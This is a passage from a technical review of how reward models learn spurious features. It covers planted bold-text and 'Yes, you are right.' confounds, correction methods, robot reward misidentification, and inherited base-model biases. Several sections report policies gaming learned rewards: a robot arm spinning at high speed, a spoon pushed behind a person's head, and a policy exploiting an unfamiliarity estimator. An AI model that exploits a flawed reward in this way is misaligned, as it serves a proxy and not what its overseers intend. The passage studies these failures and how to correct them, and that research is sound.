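The reward model trained without any bold text preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias and conclude that deleting the formatted examples isn't enough to remove such a bias. The figure is about two standard errors above 50%, and it was 49% in their later deletion run, which had a similar design. The two runs together are weak evidence that any preference remained.

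If the preference is real, it most likely comes from the base model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold text in about 40% of its own answers, and a reward model built on it may inherit a preference for the format. However, a model that often writes bold text does not necessarily score it higher. Repeating the experiment with a base model that rarely uses bold text would help settle the question.

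A model trained on the original data, with no pairs deleted or planted, preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. Ordinary data produced a bias at least as strong as the planted pairs did, even though bold text is rare in preference data of this kind (under 2% of responses, according to Zhang and colleagues). Deleting the formatted pairs removed the bias but lowered accuracy on the difficult chat questions in the benchmark RewardBench from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the smaller dataset.

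Giving the reward model two output layers, whose scores are added together during training, worked better. A penalty lowers the first score's correlation with the amount of formatting and raises the second's, and the second layer is discarded after training. Most batches contain no bold text, which makes the correlation unstable for rare formats, so the formatted pairs were grouped together and the penalty was skipped elsewhere. This reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, with 72.8% accuracy on the difficult chat questions.

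The planted bias also affected which answers were selected. When the reward model with both planted formats picked the best of several answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew. Zhang and colleagues also used this reward model to train a language model that had almost never written bold text. The language model used bold text in 4.2% of answers after one round of DPO and in 26.9% after three rounds, each with fresh answers scored by the reward model. A comparable model trained with a reward model from ordinary data reached 41.5%, so the increase can also occur without planted data.

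### When a phrase stops being reliable

In the formatting experiment, the planted feature always marked the preferred answer. Other researchers have planted phrases that mark it only some of the time, then tested the models on data where the phrases mark it less often. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question and tentatively suggests the correct answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." was put in front of the preferred response with 80% probability and in front of the rejected one otherwise. Wang, Zhao and colleagues too argue that more data can't remove this kind of confound.

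The weakness of this design is that the user is right in every prompt, so the phrase is always true, and rewarding it does harm only when a user is wrong. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) added prompts with incorrect suggestions. In training, the phrase appeared before 80% of the preferred responses to users who were right, and before 20% of the rejected responses to users who were wrong. A model that could distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones could therefore reward the phrase when it was true and penalise it when it was false, without making a mistake.

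The reward models that Ng and colleagues trained, small networks on top of the language model BERT, learned a cruder rule. The researchers varied the 80% rate in the test data, going as low as 10%, where the phrase appeared mostly before wrong answers. The standard model's worst accuracy across these tests was 47%, about the same as guessing. A model trained without the phrase would probably have scored around 65%, judging by the gaps the researchers report. These models had little knowledge of the facts, so they had few strong cues other than the phrase.

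They also tested a feature that was perfectly reliable in training, filtering shoe reviews so that all the positive ones were about colour and all the negative ones about size. The preferred response was the review's correct label, "positive" or "negative". When the test data broke this pattern, the standard model's accuracy fell as low as 31%, far worse than guessing.

The damage was much smaller with a larger model and a phrase that predicted the preferred response less reliably. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied both how many comparisons contained "Yes, you are right." and how often the phrase came before the preferred response. The table shows the results with the phrase in 80% of comparisons. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on natural test pairs, and the second is accuracy after adding the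 phrase to the rejected responses. InfoRM and DIR are correction methods.

| Phrase on the preferred side in training | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 89.5% → 91.9% | 88.0% → 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.3% → 87.5% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

The standard model learned to favour or penalise the phrase according to the labels. At 70% reliability, adding the phrase to the rejected responses lowered the model's score by 6.7 points. At 50%, where the phrase carried no information, adding it changed the score by 1 point. At 30%, the phrase was a sign of a bad answer, so adding it to the rejected responses made the test easier. When only 20% of the comparisons contained the phrase, the loss at 70% reliability shrank to 2.1 points.

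The loss is modest because a phrase that marks the better answer 70% of the time should add only ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the score. That bonus reverses a comparison only if the better answer was ahead by less than 0.85.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, planted a stronger signal, the opening "Sure, here is the response:". They added it to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If the draws were independent, exactly one response would have the phrase in 68% of pairs, and it would be the preferred one in 94% of those. A design that always puts the phrase on exactly one response, the preferred one 80% of the time, would have the same average difference between preferred and rejected responses (0.6) and the same first update. But the phrase's weight at convergence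 would be twice as large with independent draws, at 2.77 instead of 1.39.

At test time, the phrase appeared in preferred and rejected responses at the same rate, 30%. The standard model's accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 70.6% for a model trained and tested without the phrase. If the phrase was added to each response independently, only one response has it in 42% of test pairs. A model that judged those pairs by the phrase alone would be right half the time, which would lower its accuracy on them from 70.6% to 50% and its overall accuracy by about 0.42 × 20.6 = 8.7 points. The actual loss was 11.4 points, so the model probably got worse at judging the other pairs too.

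One possible reason is that the phrase stalled the learning of other features, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. But Yang and colleagues had also trained the base model beforehand to begin 80% of its responses with the phrase. The loss therefore combines the effects of this inherited bias and the dataset confound, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What the corrections achieve

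DIR did best of the corrections in the table when the phrase was 70% reliable. It trains a small extra network to identify which of two responses contains the phrase, using the difference between the reward model's internal states for each. The reward model learns to prevent the network from doing this. To train the network, someone has to know about the phrase and mark it in the data. InfoRM doesn't need these labels, because it limits how much the internal state can retain about the response in general.

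DIR seems to make the reward model penalise the phrase instead of ignoring it. A model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy with and without it, but at 50% reliability, adding the phrase to the rejected responses raised DIR's accuracy by 4.1 points. With the phrase in 40% of comparisons and 30% reliability, the increase was 6.5 points, more than double the standard model's 2.9. High accuracy on these test pairs can therefore come from penalising the phrase, which would be a problem when the user is right.

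Adding a length correction also weakened the phrase correction. With the phrase in 40% of comparisons and 70% reliability, accuracy on the altered pairs was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% with the phrase correction alone and 84.4% with both corrections. In a separate test on planted formatting, DIR reduced the preferences for bold text and lists to 51.2% and 52%. The comparison figures in that test are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so it isn't an independent replication of their experiment.

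Wang and colleagues proposed a penalty on any difference between the distributions of rewards for responses with and without the phrase. When Ng and colleagues tried this penalty on their data, it raised the worst accuracy from 47% to 54%. Their own method, CARD, reached 63%. CARD compresses each prompt and response into two sets of variables, penalises one set for carrying information about the phrase, and then trains the reward model on that set alone.

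On the shoe reviews, CARD raised the worst accuracy from 31% to 60%, but most of this gain didn't come from separating the variables. A reward model trained on both sets of variables reached 55%, and one trained only on the supposedly spurious set reached 53%. The compression step must therefore have made the shoes' colour and size harder to exploit, perhaps by discarding detail.

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, reduced the loss from their planted opening to 1.7 points, compared with 4.0 for InfoRM. It also splits the internal state into two parts and uses only one for the reward, but it has no label for the spurious feature. Instead, an extra network is trained to predict the preferred response from the unused part, and training removes from that part whatever makes the prediction possible. It's hard to see how this would get rid of the phrase, because the phrase predicts the label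 very well in the training data, so the procedure should push it into the part that determines the reward. CausalRM also limits the information in that part, much as InfoRM does, which may explain most of the improvement.

Pairs that differ in only one feature can also teach a reward model to ignore that feature, if they are labelled as ties. Moya and colleagues select ties for training by how much each one would change the model's reliance on spurious features. If a planted list pair were relabelled as a tie, training would penalise any gap between the two scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues' labels rewarded a gap.

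### Easy features win in reinforcement learning too

None of these experiments varied how easily the base model could represent the planted feature. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) did so in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, but at a different stage of RLHF, training the language model against a fixed reward model. Their experiment tests what a pretrained network learns when two features predict the same outcome, though not how reward models learn. They report that earlier work found a similar bias towards more extractable features in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers train reward models.

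GPT-2 had to continue film reviews, and a feature of the prompt determined whether the continuation should be positive or negative. In one task, it earned reward for positive text after "A film review:" and negative text after "Movie review:". The intended feature was the word "film", but the article "A" predicted the correct sentiment equally well as long as the two always appeared together. Counterexamples such as "A movie review:" showed that the article didn't matter.

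Cruz and colleagues measured how easily GPT-2 could extract a feature by training a classifier to detect it and calculating the description length in bits, as in the compression account. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description length. They averaged the length over five runs, then divided the spurious feature's average by the intended feature's. A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

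| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film", not "movie" | The article "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

Without counterexamples, the models relied more on the intended feature when it was easier to extract. The last column shows what share of training prompts had to be counterexamples for the model to earn a high reward on new prompts with only the spurious feature. The dataset had 24,576 prompts, so 1% is about 250 prompts, 5% is about 1,200, and a hundred counterexamples would be 0.4%. One task needed five times as many counterexamples as the other, but their ratios of 0.57 and 0.65 are close given the margins of error, so extractability may not explain the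 difference.

A smaller experiment with digits gave a similar result. A 15-million-parameter network had to write rising or falling sequences depending on a feature of the prompt, and the digit 2 was the spurious feature. When the intended feature was the presence of the digit 1, which was about as easy to extract as the spurious one, 10% counterexamples were enough for the network to reach more than 90% of the maximum reward. That was not enough when the intended feature was whether the first and last digits matched, which was over three times as hard to extract.

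The 50% figure for counting spaces probably overstates what the model learned. The correct response to a prompt with only the spurious feature is negative text, so a model that always writes negative text gets all of these prompts right. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward fall sharply on prompts with both features, and suggest that the model had learned to behave as if the intended feature was never there. In most tasks, counterexamples also failed to teach the model what to do when only the intended feature was present, so learning that a spurious feature is unreliable is evidently easier than learning what to use instead.

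We can't use these percentages to estimate how many counterexamples a preference dataset needs, because the intended feature always determined the reward in Cruz and colleagues' tasks, and no single feature always determines which answer a person prefers. In the Stack data, for instance, the preferred answer is already the shorter one in about 40% of comparisons, yet the reward model's scores still followed length.

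## Simulated robots: rewards learned from hundreds of comparisons

Robotics researchers routinely train reward models on only a few hundred comparisons, which few teams do for language. Errors are also easier to find in a simulation, where researchers usually know the true reward because they wrote it as a formula, such as minus the distance between a robot's hand and a target. They can use the formula to label comparisons without showing it to the reward model, then measure exactly how well the resulting robot performs.

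A comparison here is two stretches of behaviour and a label for the better one. The reward model scores every moment, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the sum of the scores over each stretch. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, to maximize the learned reward.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, though each human-labelled result comes from a single run. With 1,400 comparisons labelled by formula, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gives credit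 for behaviour that usually leads to success later. The researchers also trained robots on tasks that had no reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and a cheetah-like robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, each in under an hour.

The team collected these comparisons throughout training from the policy's latest behaviour, so the labels covered situations that the policy had only just reached. When they collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policies did much worse. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys.

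Early errors can also shape the later data, because the policy's behaviour determines what people compare. In the video game experiments, Christiano and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on a first batch of comparisons before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn something bad from an untrained reward model. A successor, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first trained the policy to imitate a human expert, so the first clips should already show some competent play.

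### Between 18 and 181 comparisons

The experiment closest to a hundred comparisons comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They had people compare short drives of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, and kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who understood the task. They divided these at random into smaller sets and learned a reward from each. The resulting policy was always near-optimal with sets of about 181 comparisons or more, but sometimes wasn't with sets of 18 to 91.

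So few comparisons can be enough here because the researchers supplied the features. The true reward was a weighted sum of them, and the reward model only had to learn the weights.

Knox and colleagues also found that a better assumption about how people choose helps most when data is scarce. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total, but most people would prefer the second. The team instead assumed that people choose based on regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. This assumption predicted the human choices better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the usual assumption and 0.69 for guessing. It also produced near-optimal policies more often from the small sets.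 Its advantage in average performance was statistically significant at about 36 and 91 comparisons, but not at 18.

### High accuracy, wrong behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained their reward models only on comparisons made before the policy began to learn. The inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward, along with irrelevant measurements. One of the three tasks is Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

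The team generated runs from an expert policy that took random actions between 0 and 100% of the time, and used the true reward to label every possible pair of runs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the second is the success rate of the policy trained on that model.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
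|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4.0% | 96.2%, 5.3% | 96.6%, 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 5.7% | 96.0%, 43.7% | 97.6%, 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9%, 0.0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning wasn't to blame, because it did find behaviour that the reward model scored higher. With the largest dataset, the Reacher reward model gave an average score of 45.0 to the policy trained on it and only 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward. By the true reward, the first policy scored −42.7 and the second −5.6. The first policy had learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast.

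To put the feeding error in numbers, let d be the spoon's position minus the mouth's along the front-to-back axis. Then d is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward penalises the distance |d|, as well as other things such as spilled food.

1. Most training runs approach from the front, where −|d| and d are the same number. Moving the spoon from −20 cm to −5 cm raises both by 15.
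2. A reward model that has learned "higher d is better" therefore labels these comparisons correctly. This rule is also simpler than one that has to reverse direction at the mouth.
3. Behind the head, the rules disagree. At +20 cm, the correct term is −20, but the learned one is +20.
4. The policy looks for the highest learned reward, so it moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

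The held-out comparisons come from the same kind of runs as the training data, so they mostly can't reveal the mistake. In this dataset confound, the reward model uses the right measurement rather than an irrelevant feature, but learns the wrong relationship between that measurement and reward.

### Irrelevant inputs and wrong labels

Reacher's problem was mostly irrelevant inputs. Of the 13 numbers that describe each moment, eight have no effect on the true reward, including the joints' angular velocities. In the training data, high speed happened to correlate with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the policy could spin the arm so fast that speed outweighed everything else in the learned reward. As Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs one by one, performance improved almost linearly. Removing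 them didn't help in the feeding task, as one would expect if the main error there lies in how the model uses a relevant input.

A reward model can also fail because it lacks an input. When the feeding reward model couldn't observe the food, its policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and succeeded only 4% of the time. In itch scratching, the model had all the raw measurements but didn't learn to detect a scratch from them. Adding an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred improved performance drastically.

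Surprisingly, a little label noise made the policies far worse. One simulated user chose between runs according to Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was still at least as high as with perfect labels. Adding comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the policies even worse. In these experiments, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data that reached only 98.5%.

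To see how this can happen, the team measured the distance between each learned feeding reward and the true one, where zero means equivalent. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the training runs (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in the situations that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). A larger network showed the same reversal compared with a smaller one. Validation accuracy measures only the fit to the training runs.

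### What 67 times as much data changed

Tien and colleagues conclude that the learned rewards fail regardless of data size. This is a fair conclusion for Reacher and itch scratching. With more data, Reacher's success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, and its average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The conclusion is too strong for feeding, where success rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, although the policy still fell well short of the one trained on the true reward.

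The datasets also grew less than the number of comparisons suggests. Pairing every run with every other gives 780 comparisons for 40 runs and 52,326 for 324 runs, so the number of comparisons grew 67-fold while the number of runs grew only eightfold. With every pair compared, a hundred comparisons would cover about 15 runs. If the spoon never went behind the head in those runs, more comparisons among them would not provide evidence about that case.

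In one additional task, more data did correct an early error. HalfCheetah, the cheetah-like robot from the earlier experiments, is rewarded almost entirely for its forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the reward model reached 97.1% validation accuracy but scored the poor policy trained on it well above the policy trained on the true reward. With 7,140, it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the better one clearly higher. The early mistake looks like a sampling error, caused by a coincidence among 40 runs that disappeared among 120. The policy trained with the largest dataset still did badly, but that was a failure of reinforcement learning, because the reward model ranked the policies correctly.

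The team also tried adding fresh comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled every new pair and continued training the same reward model. The policies still performed poorly, even though test accuracy stayed high. Fresh comparisons evidently don't always help, but the team never restarted this reward model, which had already learned from a full offline dataset, and that early training may have been part of the problem.

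### When chance decides between two goals

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds in which a misleading feature accompanies the real goal. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success, but the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

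In a grid with lava to avoid, the standard method earned an average of 8.7 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread is large because the reward model learned the real goal in some runs and the misleading one in others. The seed can affect both the network's starting weights and the choice of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

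Chen and colleagues' own method, IMPEC, earned 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. It keeps the runs in a sorted list and chooses each new run by how much its rank would reveal about the reward. A few answers place the new run, and its position implies a label against every other run in the list. Sorting 15 runs this way takes at most 45 consistent answers and yields 105 labels. However, one wrong answer can corrupt many labels, and the method was tested with little noise. Chen and colleagues consider the statistical evidence for its advantage not particularly strong. Two existing methods that choose comparisons one pair at a time often did no better than the standard method.

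People can also resolve the ambiguity by saying why they chose. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. These choices fit a preference for size and a preference for red equally well. In the paper's method, a language model turns a reason such as "because it picks up the large box" into a direction in the network's internal space. Training then fits the choice using only the part of each run's representation that lies along this direction. In tests where colour and size no longer went together, and in related tests, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods it was compared with.

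### Pairs that people can tell apart

A common way to get by with fewer labels is to train several reward models and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. In theory these pairs are the most informative, but Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that people often couldn't tell the two clips apart, for example when they differed only slightly in joint angle. The researchers let users skip such pairs and chose more of the pairs at random.

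Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, measured how much two clips have to differ before people can choose between them. They showed five people a reference video of a four-legged robot and asked which of two other clips was closer to it in body height and tilt. Each person judged the same 105 pairs. When the two clips were about equally close to the reference, people couldn't decide in around 60% of cases. Once the difference was large enough, all five chose correctly every time.

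Their method trains a second network to predict which pairs of clips people can tell apart, and rewards policies for behaving in distinguishable ways. It also trains each new policy from scratch, because a policy that continues from the last one tends to produce similar clips. The team tested the method with a simulated user who couldn't judge close pairs. Under the strictest of three thresholds for how different the clips had to be, a version without the reward for distinguishable behaviour needed more than three times as many comparisons. Standard methods that compare clips from a single policy failed to learn the target posture within 2,000 comparisons.

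A pair can be easy to judge without settling the important question, as with the front-facing spoon runs. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore aim comparisons at features that the robot's earlier teaching data covered poorly, and tell the person which features to look at. In simulation, the targeting performed up to 30.8% better than standard active selection when there were few comparisons. In a user study, targeting the comparisons and telling people which features to look at each helped, and doing both helped more.

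### A new task in a hundred comparisons or fewer

Hejna and Sadigh's main idea was to pretrain the reward model on related tasks. For example, data on opening windows and drawers might help a robot learn to open doors. They pretrained on ten tasks and searched for starting weights that a few updates could adapt to any one of them. On new tasks, the pretrained reward model generally needed a twentieth as many comparisons as an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used. When the task was to run at an unfamiliar speed, it needed about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000.

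This made real human labels practical. One expert user taught four tasks with 36, 48, 64 and 100 comparisons, including skipped ones. Hejna and Sadigh also compared four users on one of these tasks. Performance declined when a user's choices agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time.

The low counts leave out the pretraining data. For the manipulation tasks, this data covered 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, with 6,000 formula-labelled comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. *UBP2* (2026) instead starts without earlier data or pretrained models, arguing that this is a more realistic test of how efficiently a method uses feedback.

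Pretraining can also bias the reward model. In a door-closing task, a robot can succeed by slamming its arm into the door. PEBBLE made some progress this way, but the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that pretraining can hold a reward model too close to what it already knows, and expect training from scratch to work better on very unfamiliar tasks.

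They also found that the way the model is updated on new comparisons affects its performance. After each batch of labels, their method resets the model to its pretrained weights and retrains it on all the labels collected so far. A version that continued from its latest weights generally did worse on the manipulation tasks. This is consistent with the order of the comparisons affecting what the model learns, but the two versions also used different update procedures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

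### What carries over to language models

The feeding error doesn't depend on the size of the network. If two rules give the same answer on every comparison, the model may learn whichever is easier. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows this with a language reward model that has to pick the odd one out among five foods. If four of the foods in training are always fruits and the fifth is not, "not a fruit" is always the right answer. On other categories, such models often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, probably because they had learned this rule. Testing on the training category wouldn't have revealed the problem, just as Tien and colleagues' test runs didn't reveal theirs.

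The numbers of comparisons don't carry over to language reward models. Tien and colleagues' Reacher network has two hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters. It starts from random weights, so it has no inherited bias but also no prior knowledge, and it has to learn from the comparisons alone that distance matters. A language reward model starts with billions of pretrained parameters and may already represent the intended feature. In that respect it is more like Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained model.

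The accuracies aren't comparable either, because Tien and colleagues' main results use perfect labels and many of their pairs compare a nearly expert run with a nearly random one. This makes 96.6% accuracy much easier to reach than it would be on answers that human labelers disagree about.

Robot policies can also move much further from the training data. Tien and colleagues trained theirs from scratch over a million steps, whereas RLHF usually starts with a capable language model and penalises drift from it. The team did try penalising unfamiliar behaviour, but they estimated unfamiliarity with a separate network, and the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too. Language model developers can calculate drift directly from the original and trained models' probabilities, so their penalty doesn't have this weakness.

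## Whether early errors persist when more data arrives

Among the simulated robots, more comparisons corrected the cheetah's reward model, whose error looked like a coincidence. They hardly improved the arm's reward model, whose error was present throughout the data source. Whether an early error persists in a language reward model should likewise depend on its cause. Sampling error should fade as comparisons accumulate, but a dataset confound should remain until somebody changes the data. An inherited bias should fade only to the extent that the comparisons contradict it. If the order of training matters, an error could outlast the data that caused it.

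### What more data dilutes

Suppose that in each of the first hundred comparisons, exactly one response contains a list. People don't care about lists, but the response with the list wins 60 times by luck. The linear model from the theory section then gives lists a weight of ln(60/40) = 0.41. We then add comparisons in which lists win half the time and retrain the model to convergence on all the data.

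| Total comparisons | Weight left by the early coincidence | Typical weight on an irrelevant feature | Weight on length if longer answers win 59.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 ± 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.39 ± 0.02 |

The early coincidence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. But a larger dataset has coincidences of its own, with a typical size of 2/√n, so total sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. More data reduces the margin of error on the weight for length, but not the weight itself.

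The few relevant experiments agree. On the Stack data, for example, the correlation between reward and length persisted through tens of thousands of ordinary comparisons but disappeared when the data was balanced by length. A confound can matter less as data grows, even if its correlation with the labels stays the same. The WorldPM models' rewards correlated less with length as training went on, presumably because the models had learned other features that determined the outcome of more comparisons.

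### Love and freedom after 100,000 comparisons

Inherited bias has the most direct evidence. Christian and colleagues measured the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" by scoring words as one-word answers to a prompt and ranking them by reward. They then compared the median ranks of two groups of words from a psychological dictionary: agency words, which are about individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion words, which are about relationships (love, family, friendship).

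The test covered ten leading public reward models and 54 prompts. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best. On average, the ten top-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

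The same split exists in the base models. To find it, the team scored each word by

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p and q are the word's probabilities under Gemma and Llama. The logarithms give the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and the first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the difference usually grew with model size, so a larger base model is unlikely to solve the problem.

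Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical comparisons and settings. On the 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the first snapshot and narrowed over the first four. It levelled off after roughly 50,000 comparisons, about a third of the way through training, and neither the rest of the first pass nor the second pass closed it. Training moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

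The plateau doesn't prove that this bias is unusually persistent. By update 4,000 of 9,578, the models' rankings of all words already correlated at about 0.75 (Llama) and 0.85 (Gemma) with their final rankings, so most other preferences had also settled. The team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and learns a small correction to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the bias. Few of the Skywork comparisons are likely to bear on whether love is better than freedom, and a bias that the data rarely contradicts is unlikely to fade much.

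In runs on a second data source with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. That many weren't enough in an exploratory run with Qwen2.5-3B, whose reward model favoured communion more strongly than Gemma's. On the Skywork data, the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models didn't narrow during training and may have widened. Another team's public reward models still differed by base model after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its biases too.

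None of these results cover the first hundred comparisons, since the first snapshot came after about 16,000 and the smallest complete run used 13,000. The gap might be smaller at a hundred because the new output layer starts with random or zero weights, so its ranking of words is arbitrary before training. The bias is in the base model's internal states and appears in the scores only after the output layer learns to use them. This must happen within the first 16,000 comparisons, but nobody has measured when.

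A study of DPO suggests that a model's initial preferences are hard to reverse even when the data contradicts them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed three language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, through training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Until the models began to overfit, DPO rarely reversed their ranking of two responses and mostly widened the margin on pairs they already ranked correctly. This doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because a DPO model starts with a probability for every response and so already ranks them, while a reward model's new output layer starts with no learned ranking.

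### Continuing from an old model

A team that trained a reward model on its first hundred comparisons and now has 10,000 can either start again from the base model with all the data or continue training the old reward model. Starting again discards whatever the old model learned, including its errors. In the linear model, early errors also fade if training continues. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on an irrelevant feature that appears in every pair loses about a quarter of its size at each update, so about 6% is left after ten updates. In a neural network, the starting point may affect the final weights.

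*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) showed that the starting point can affect a model's final accuracy. Ash and Adams trained image classifiers to convergence on a random half of a dataset, then on all of it, and compared them with classifiers trained on all of it from the start. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 78.0% accuracy on held-out images from a fresh start and 74.4% when continued. Continuing did not lower accuracy on the training data. Logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum like the linear reward model's, reached 33.8% from a fresh start and 33.3% when continued.

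Both halves came from the same source, so a confound can't explain the loss. A few passes over the first half were enough to cause damage. When images arrived in batches of 1,000 and the network was trained to convergence after each batch, the gap grew as data accumulated. A team that updated its reward model with every weekly delivery of comparisons would be doing roughly the same thing.

Ash and Adams closed most of the gap by shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before each new round. Later work mostly supports this remedy. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), it was the most effective single fix, and combining it with other techniques narrowed the remaining gap further. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025), continued training with this fix was faster and more accurate than starting over. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*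 (2025) closed the gap by raising the learning rate again at the right time, provided the weights hadn't grown too large in the first phase.

These networks classify images, start from random weights and often train for hundreds of passes, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained network and usually trains for one or two. Ash and Adams note that their result doesn't conflict with the success of pretraining when data is scarce. Shrinking a reward model's weights would also damage what it learned in pretraining, so restarting training from the base model is the more natural remedy.

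Research on critical learning periods suggests that the timing of bad data matters as well as its amount. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), 40 passes of blurred images did the most lasting damage when they came at around the 30th pass, and little or none when they came late. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), networks with two input channels never learned to combine them properly if one was blurred early on, even after many clean examples.

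*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the effect even in networks with several purely linear layers, and it was stronger in deeper ones. For a reward model, the equivalent of blur might be a run of early comparisons whose labels don't depend on correctness. But the base model has already gone through an early phase during pretraining, so these results may apply more to pretraining data than to preference data.

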